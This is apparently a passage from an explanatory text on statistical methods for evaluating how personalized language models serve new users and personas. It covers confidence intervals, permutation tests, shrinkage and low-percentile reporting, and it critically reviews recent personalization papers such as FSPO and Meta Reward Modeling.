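An evaluator might respond by publishing a score for every persona. In the invented dataset, each of the twelve new personas has ten examples in new contexts. Suppose the assistant satisfies seven of Carla's ten requests. For independent examples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a success rate p in n examples is

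( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z = 1.96, the 95% interval for Carla runs from about 40% to 89%, so the assistant may be failing her on more than half of her requests or satisfying her on almost nine in ten. The usual formula is worse with so few examples, and for nine successes out of ten it gives an impossible upper limit of 109%. Fifty requests with the same success rate would narrow Carla's interval to between 56% and 81%. The design effect doesn't apply to these intervals because they concern Carla alone.

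Readers of a list of twelve scores will probably look first at the lowest. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 70% for every persona. Each then has a 4.7% chance of scoring 40% or less on ten examples, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does so is

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹² ≈ 0.44

If the assistant served all twelve personas equally well, the lowest of their scores would still average about 46%. Even with fifty examples per persona, it would average about 59%.

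The lowest score can also be too high, because the test may leave out the worst-served users. Twelve personas drawn at random have a 28% chance of including nobody from the worst-served tenth of users. Noise pushes the lowest score down, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel the upward error from testing a small sample.

### Testing whether personas really differ

The same noise can make it look as if a few users get most of the benefit from personalization. For each of 323 users, Romanova and colleagues calculated how much accuracy changed when the model received the user's own history instead of a random user's. The 10% of users with the largest changes, up or down, accounted for 51% of the total absolute change. But each user had only about five test items, so one or two answers could produce a very large change.

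They used a permutation test to estimate how much concentration to expect by chance. Each item had a pair of outcomes, one with each history, and they shuffled these pairs among the users while keeping each user's number of items the same. This preserves the average gain but removes any real differences between users. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every user's change is the same size and close to 1 when a few users account for nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.761 in the real data and 0.758 after shuffling. For a smaller model, the figures were 0.727 and 0.720.

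The standard deviation of the gains across users was 0.323, compared with 0.294 after shuffling, and it was higher than the shuffled value in all six training runs. In three of the six, the probability of getting a value that high by chance was below 5%, before any correction for running several tests. Users therefore probably differ in how much they benefit, but five items per user are too few to identify who benefits most.

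An evaluator can run a similar test on the twelve personas by repeatedly shuffling their 120 scores across personas and recording the lowest persona average each time. If the overall average is 70%, the lowest is 30% or less in about 9% of shuffles and 20% or less in about 1%, so a persona would have to average 20% or less to stand out at the usual 5% level. Testing the spread of all twelve averages is more sensitive. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a standard deviation of 24 points would be good evidence that personas differ, even if no single persona stands out.

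### Pooling personas by attribute

One remedy is to report results for groups of personas instead of individuals. Kempermann and colleagues had only six questions for each client but twelve clients at each level of vulnerability in each subject, so they could report an average for each level.

Averages for small groups of personas are imprecise. Suppose six of the twelve test personas read on phones and six on laptops, with ten examples each and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2. Each group's average has a standard error of 9.9 points, and the two averages would have to differ by about 31 points before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The evaluator needs more personas in each group, and even then a group average can hide poor results for one phone reader if the other five are served well.

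She also has to choose the attribute before seeing the scores. If she compares the personas on ten unrelated yes-or-no attributes, none of which affects the scores, there is about a 40% chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5% level.

### Shrinking noisy scores

Hierarchical models keep a separate estimate for each persona but move the noisy ones towards what the other personas' results suggest. In the simplest version,

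estimate = w × the persona's own score + (1 − w) × the overall average

w = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The weight w grows with the number of examples n and with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. With ten examples and a ρ of 0.2, w is 0.71, so a score of 40% becomes 49% when the overall average is 70%. With a ρ of 0.05, the same score becomes 60%. If personas don't differ at all, every estimate is 70%.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a more elaborate version for estimating language models' accuracy by topic. They replaced the overall average with a prediction for each topic, based on features such as the model's confidence in its answers. Over many repeated samples, the squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the plain topic averages. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, but on some datasets they contained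 the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, though mostly at least 90%. Shrinkage helped least where topics had many questions, and it increased the error on one set of tasks.

Adding a predictor of performance can improve estimates from small samples more than shrinking them towards a common average. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. The plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking barely reduced it. Also using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly cut the error to 6.1 points, and grouping related tasks cut it to 5.9. For an assistant, a comparable predictor might be how well earlier versions satisfied each persona.

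No single model was best in every case. On the PRISM ratings, grouping the results by chatbot reduced the error when an automatic judge's score was the only predictor, but increased it when the model also used details of the conversation. Kawano and colleagues choose between models by cross-validation, which fits each model on part of the sample and compares its estimates with averages from the rest. Those averages are also noisy, so the researchers subtract an estimate of that noise. Without this correction, the cross-validation estimate of the error was several times too large.

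Shrinkage can hide poor results for the people an evaluator may be worried about. If the assistant really satisfies only 40% of Carla's requests, her shrunken score will tend to be about 49%. That score also depends on ρ, which is hard to estimate from a small number of personas. The earlier estimate from eight validation personas put ρ anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.85, so a raw score of 40% could become anything from 54% to 41%. The evaluator should therefore publish the raw scores next to the shrunken ones.

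### A low percentile over many users

With enough users, an evaluator can report the assistant's performance for a user near the bottom of the range rather than for the worst-served user. Amazon-WILDS uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so a tenth of reviewers get lower accuracy. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) kept this measure because the aim is a model that works for a wide range of reviewers.

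Koh and colleagues found that accuracy for new reviewers averaged 71.9%, with a 10th percentile of 53.8% and a range from 12% to 100%. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so most of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile reflects real differences between reviewers. The 10th percentile for familiar reviewers was 57.3%, so low accuracy for some people isn't mainly due to their being new. None of the four alternative training methods they tried raised the 10th percentile for new reviewers.

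The measure works because each reviewer has 75 test reviews. With only ten each, chance would put the 10th percentile at 50% even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. That is lower than the 10th percentile found with 75 reviews each, where accuracy really did differ between reviewers. Evaluators should therefore also report the 10th percentile they would expect if the model were equally accurate for everyone, as Koh and colleagues did.

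Estimating the 10th percentile of user scores also takes many users. With 60 users, the 95% interval runs from the second-lowest score to the eleventh-lowest. With 12, the 10th percentile is little more than the lowest score. A low 10th percentile doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because some reviewers may write text that gives little hint of their rating.

### More examples for chosen personas

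If the assistant seems to serve a few personas badly, the evaluator can test those personas further. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a hierarchical method that stops testing once results are clear enough and focuses further testing on the most uncertain prompts and groups. An evaluator worried about harm might instead focus on the personas with the lowest scores.

Suppose she takes the three lowest-scoring of the twelve personas and collects 40 new requests from each, which adds 120 examples, as many as the original test. A persona who scores 40% on the new requests has a Wilson interval of 26% to 55%, and one who scores 70% has an interval of 55% to 82%, so she can usually tell a real problem from bad luck. She should leave the first ten requests out of these personas' new scores, because she chose the personas for doing badly on them. She should also leave the new requests out of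 the overall average, or the worst-served personas will count for too much.

Within each persona, the new requests should be a random sample. Many companies would find it easier to review the conversations users complained about, but this can bias estimates of satisfaction. Kawano and colleagues found such a bias when they sampled PRISM so that answers users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Collecting more ratings in the same way did not remove the bias.

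### What a report should state

A report on unseen personas should include:

- the number of test personas and contexts, and the smallest, median and largest number of examples per persona;
- what was new in the test, how the evaluator divided the users, and what the model received about each new user;
- the average score, whether it gives equal weight to users or to requests, and an interval that allows for grouping by persona;
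- the same model's score on new examples from familiar personas, and the scores of the baselines;
- a separate score for each context;
- scores for groups of personas, with the number of personas in each group and the date when the evaluator chose the groups;
- a low percentile, if there are enough users and examples, and the value that chance alone would give;
- for any persona discussed individually, the number of examples, an interval, and whether the evaluator chose that persona because of its score;
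- raw scores for every persona, and the model behind any shrunken ones;
- who or what graded the answers, whether the grader saw the persona's profile, and how often it agreed with people.

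## Judging published results on new users

Four recent papers tested models on people, or simulated people, who had supplied no training data. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on synthetic users, then tested it on other synthetic users and on 50 real people. Cai and colleagues held out half of the users in two datasets of human judgements to test a method called Meta Reward Modeling. Tang and colleagues tested each of their 50 famous people on a model trained on 40 others. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly reward models adapt to new simulated users. All four gave the model past choices by each new user, or a profile inferred from such choices, so they tested few-shot adaptation.

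The table compares each result with the result for a model trained without user information. The figures for Singh and colleagues are the percentage of times a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. GPT-4o judged the synthetic test, and the participants judged the other test. The remaining figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the answer the user preferred.

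| New users | What the model received | Without user information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: personas from a pool of 1,500 | 8 past choices | 72.4 | 82.6 |
| Singh and colleagues: 50 people | Their own past choices | Not tested | 68.2 |
| Cai and colleagues: about 640 people in PRISM | About 3 dialogues | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Cai and colleagues: 20 Reddit annotators | 50 pairs | 67.8 | 69.0 |
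| Tang and colleagues: famous people, ten at a time | 2 past questions with the preferred answers | 54 | 59 |
| Dong and colleagues: simulated users | 30 pairs | 74 | 83 |

### What the user's information added

Few-shot preference optimization, or FSPO, trains a model to infer a person's taste from a few choices. Each training step starts with one user. The prompt contains several of her past choices between two answers, followed by another of her questions, and training makes the answer she preferred more likely than the one she rejected. If π is the probability that the model gives an answer and π₀ the probability before this stage of training, the loss is

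margin = log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

loss = ( margin − 1/(2β) )²

The loss is lowest when the margin between the two answers reaches a fixed target set by β, so training doesn't keep widening it. The prompt includes past choices, so the model can use a new user's choices without retraining.

On personas and questions that were both new, FSPO beat Llama 3.2 3B without this training 82.6% of the time. A model given the same kind of training but no user information beat it 72.4% of the time, so about two-thirds of FSPO's gain over 50% required no knowledge of the user. Singh and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two trained models. If the odds of winning multiply, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model behind most preference training, FSPO would beat the other trained model about 64% of the time, which is still a real advantage but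 much smaller than one would infer from the 82.6% win rate.

Meta Reward Modeling gained less. It gives each user a reward model of the form

reward = w₁ × φ₁(x, y) + w₂ × φ₂(x, y)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are scoring functions that everyone shares, x is the question and y the answer. Only the two weights belong to the user. Training looks for starting weights from which one small correction, based on a new user's few choices, will give good predictions.

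For new PRISM users, this was 0.7 points more accurate than a single reward model for everyone, which was 4.7 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Cai and colleagues also report a higher accuracy for their method, 65.2%, but that version uses embeddings from a newer pretrained model than most of the methods they compared it with. They mark that result as statistically significant over 20 random splits, but the splits all reuse the same people.

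Cai and colleagues tested six other personalized versions on PRISM, and only one beat the single model for new users, by 0.3 points. According to Kang, Rezk and colleagues (2025) also found that non-personalized baselines often match or exceed personalized methods, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of the resulting answers. Kang also cites two studies in which personalized methods did better. One introduced LoRe, which learns a separate set of weights for each user. When Cai and colleagues tested LoRe on new users, it was 1.1 points worse than the single model on PRISM and 0.8 points better on Reddit, where each person supplied more data. Whether personalization helps may therefore depend on the dataset.

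Cai and colleagues gave extra weight in training to the users whose choices were hardest to predict. This raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Even scores this far below 50% are weak evidence that the model serves some people worse, because each person had only about three test dialogues. If everyone had ten test pairs (a guess, because the paper doesn't give the number) and the model were 65% accurate for all of them, chance alone would put the lowest tenth at 37%, the lowest fifth at 44% and the lower half at 53%. The reported figures are 38%, 44% and 53%.

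In WikiPersonas, two past examples raised accuracy on new people from 54% to 59%, and a profile the model inferred from four examples raised it to 60%. A profile GPT-4 wrote from the person's name raised it to 65%. But Tang and colleagues also found that the model did better with somebody else's profile than with none. Using the right profile instead of the wrong one made little difference on questions written for one person, but much more on questions shared by people who disagree.

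Tang and colleagues suggest that the wrong profile helped because people's preferences overlap and because the same instructions surrounded every profile. So some of the 5- or 6-point gain probably came from something other than knowing the person. The other three papers don't report a test with the wrong profile, although Romanova and Byrne and their colleagues found such swaps very informative in their studies of mismatched histories.

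### How new the users were

The participation gap was close to zero wherever researchers measured it on the same model. Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.8% on familiar PRISM users and 64.9% on new ones. The four models that Tang and colleagues fine-tuned lost between 0 and 2 points on new personas. These results are encouraging for a company about to launch, but on PRISM the model gained so little from individual users that it had little to lose with new ones.

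Some of the results may also be explained by how closely the new users resemble those in training. Singh and colleagues wrote 30 personas for each combination of age, region and gender. Unless they held out whole combinations, nearly every new persona matched some training personas in age group, region and gender.

The film review task was a harder test. The model was trained on users who wanted, for example, concise reviews or negative ones, and then tested on users who wanted both. With eight examples, its win rate was 80.4% for the familiar users and 73.6% for the new combinations. A version of FSPO that first writes a description of the user fell from 92.3% to 84.6%. However, two yes-or-no preferences allow only four combinations, so the drop of 7 or 8 points is weak evidence of how the model would handle combinations of other preferences.

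The simulated users in Dong and colleagues' test come from PersonalLLM, a dataset by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024). It has eight basic users, each a different pretrained reward model, and its new users are mixtures of those eight. A method that has learned the eight therefore only has to estimate the mixture, which is much easier than learning a taste that no training user had.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods but tested only one of the specialised ones, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), on new users. GPO trains a small network to predict a user's next choice from embeddings of earlier ones. It was 83% accurate with 30 preference pairs from each new user and 85% accurate with 100, as good as a model trained on one user's full data. Two simpler methods did little or no better than a single model for everyone, which was 74% accurate. Using the reward model of the most similar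 existing user gave 73% to 75%, and fine-tuning the single model on the new user's pairs gave 71% to 73%.

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing new kinds of user. They chose famous people who differ along 11 dimensions, such as politics, diet and religion. For each dimension, they trained a model without the people chosen for it, then tested the model on those people. On the shared questions that divide people, accuracy was lower for 8 of the 11 dimensions than when the model had trained on others from the same dimension. On questions specific to one person, it was lower for 6 of the 11, about what chance would produce, though politicians were a clear exception. These models seem to handle a new person better than a new subject of disagreement.

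### How many examples a newcomer has to give

A company needs to know when personalization starts to pay off. Singh and colleagues varied the number of past choices for new synthetic users.

| Past choices supplied | Wins against the untrained model, % |
|---|---|
| None, in a model trained without user information | 72.4 |
| 1 | 65.7 |
| 2 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 72.1 |
| 8 | 82.6 |

With four choices or fewer, FSPO did no better than a model given no information about the user. On these figures, Carla would be better off with the general model during her first few visits. The gain from four choices to eight is also oddly large, at 10.5 points, compared with 3.6 from one to two and 2.8 from two to four. The table has no error bars, so it would be worth repeating the test with six and sixteen choices before building a product around eight.

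In the tests by Cai and colleagues, every method's accuracy on new users rose steadily with the number of examples. Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate throughout, while LoRe improved noticeably only with more examples. The shared starting point was essential. When the researchers learned each person's weights separately instead, accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1%, below the single model's 64.2%.

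The number of pairs needed also depends on the person. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of several famous people and varied the amount of data. The model for Donald Trump needed about 60 pairs to beat the untrained model, while the one for the actress Halle Berry needed fewer than 20. Even with 30 pairs, the smallest number in Dong and colleagues' test, a new customer would have to read and compare 60 answers, and few people would do that before getting any benefit.

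### The cost to safety and reasoning

Fine-tuning on personal preferences can damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that was already good at recognising safe answers and sound reasoning. They fine-tuned it on three datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a general test for reward models. One dataset, P-SOUPS, has synthetic users with opposing preferences, such as simple versus expert explanations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

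| Training data | Ability | Before fine-tuning | One model for everyone | One model per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Safety | 92 | 83 | 88 |
| PersonalLLM | Reasoning | 84 | 75 | 83 |
| P-SOUPS | Safety | 92 | 70 | 82 |
| P-SOUPS | Reasoning | 84 | 58 | 77 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Safety | 92 | 87 | 93 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Reasoning | 84 | 83 | 84 |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and warn that personalization can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, but the model without personalization lost more than the personal models in every row. The damage seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data, and pooling users who contradict each other makes it worse. On P-SOUPS, the single model lost 22 points on safety and still predicted people's choices no better than chance. Personal models lost 10 points on safety there, which is serious,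 but these figures give a company no reason to choose the single model over personal ones.

Tang and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave the model profiles of people who were not in the training data. Safety and factual accuracy improved, but reasoning got worse with every profile. Results on these general tests varied by up to 10% from one profile to another. Without a profile, the model performed much as it had before fine-tuning. An evaluator should run safety tests with several of the new users' profiles in the prompt, because the change may not appear without one.

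### Whether synthetic personas can stand in for people

Much of this evidence comes from synthetic users, and there are good reasons to use them. PERSONA has 1,586 profiles, enough to hold out hundreds for testing, and other researchers can repeat a test on the same ones. Synthetic data is also cheap. Tang and colleagues produced 10,000 labelled pairs with about $500 of calls to OpenAI's models and about 11 days of computing on a graphics processor.

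Researchers know a synthetic user's true profile, so they can also measure how close a method comes to the best possible result, which nobody can do for a real person. In Singh and colleagues' test, the ceiling was the 90.9% of comparisons won by an untrained model with the true profile in its prompt. The version of FSPO that writes its own description of the user won 90.3%.

The main worry is that synthetic users are too alike and too predictable. Zollo and colleagues found that prompting a language model to play different personas produces only about half as much diversity of preferences as their mixtures of reward models. The first personas that Singh and colleagues generated were so vague that GPT-4o's choices on their behalf were almost random, with an entropy of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The researchers added details until this fell to 0.13, and they also regenerated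 data when users disagreed too much. Both steps made sense for training, because a model can't learn from random labels, but real people are inconsistent, so a test on these synthetic users will probably be too easy.

The answers can be artificial too. According to Tang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote an answer for PERSONA without seeing the profile and then revised it to suit the profile. The revised answer may therefore cater to the persona much more obviously than an ordinary answer would, which would make the preferred answer easy to spot.

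Using a model as the judge is another difficulty. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label their synthetic users' preferences and to judge which model served those users better, so FSPO could benefit from learning GPT-4o's tendencies. The same could happen with GPT-4 in WikiPersonas. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that people and model judges disagreed. Singh and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which GPT-4o's choice changed when they reversed the order of the answers. That makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many close comparisons and so probably raises the winning model's percentage.

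GPO is a useful check because researchers have tested it on both simulated and real users. On the simulated users in PersonalLLM, it was 9 points more accurate than a single model after 30 pairs. When Cai and colleagues tested it on real people, it tied with the single model on PRISM and led by 0.2 points on Reddit. The Reddit annotators had supplied 50 pairs each, so a shortage of examples can't explain the small lead there. The two teams used different underlying models, which may explain some of the difference, but the Reddit annotators also disagreed with each other much less than the simulated users did. Dong and colleagues found that at least one user dissented on 87% of the PersonalLLM questions and 49% of the Reddit ones.

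One result seems to point the other way. Singh and colleagues also trained FSPO on PRISM and report that it predicted 82.8% of new people's choices, compared with 61.7% for a model trained without user information. If that is right, it is by far the best evidence that a model can adapt to real newcomers. However, none of the methods Cai and colleagues tested on new PRISM users exceeded 65.2%. The two papers report similar figures for non-personalized models, so the 82.8% figure needs explaining.

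The appendix that reports this result doesn't say how many people the researchers held out or how they divided each person's data between the prompt and the test. A PRISM conversation contains several candidate answers. If pairs of answers from the same conversation appeared in both the prompt and the test, the prompt could have revealed the preferred answer. This is only a guess, but the result needs replicating with each conversation kept entirely in one or the other.

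The study with real participants avoids the problem of using a model as the judge. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, with equal numbers from each gender and continent. The participants first made nine choices between pairs of answers, which became the examples in the prompt. They then compared FSPO's answers with a baseline's on 11 new questions that asked for a recommendation. The researchers kept the length, format and number of suggestions similar so that participants wouldn't prefer FSPO's answers just because they were longer.

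People preferred FSPO to the untrained model 68.2% of the time, and to a model fine-tuned to imitate varied answers from the synthetic data 72.3% of the time. The paper's significance test treats every choice as independent, although each person made several. The paper also doesn't report how many people saw each baseline. If only 25 people compared FSPO with the untrained model on all 11 questions, and the correlation between one person's choices (ρ) is 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 78%. That is still above 50%, so the preference for FSPO is very unlikely to be due to chance in who took part.

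The synthetic test therefore predicted the right winner but probably exaggerated the margin, since the win rate was 14 points lower with people. A single comparison can't show whether synthetic users would rank several methods in the same order as people do. It also doesn't show why people preferred FSPO. On synthetic users, a model trained without any user information beat the untrained model 72.4% of the time, a higher rate than FSPO achieved with people. The participants may have preferred FSPO's answers for their general quality, whether or not the answers suited them personally.

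To help settle the question, each participant could compare two FSPO answers, one based on her own nine choices and one based on another participant's. If each person made 11 such comparisons and ρ were 0.2, about 50 people, as many as Singh and colleagues recruited, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% for answers based on participants' own choices.
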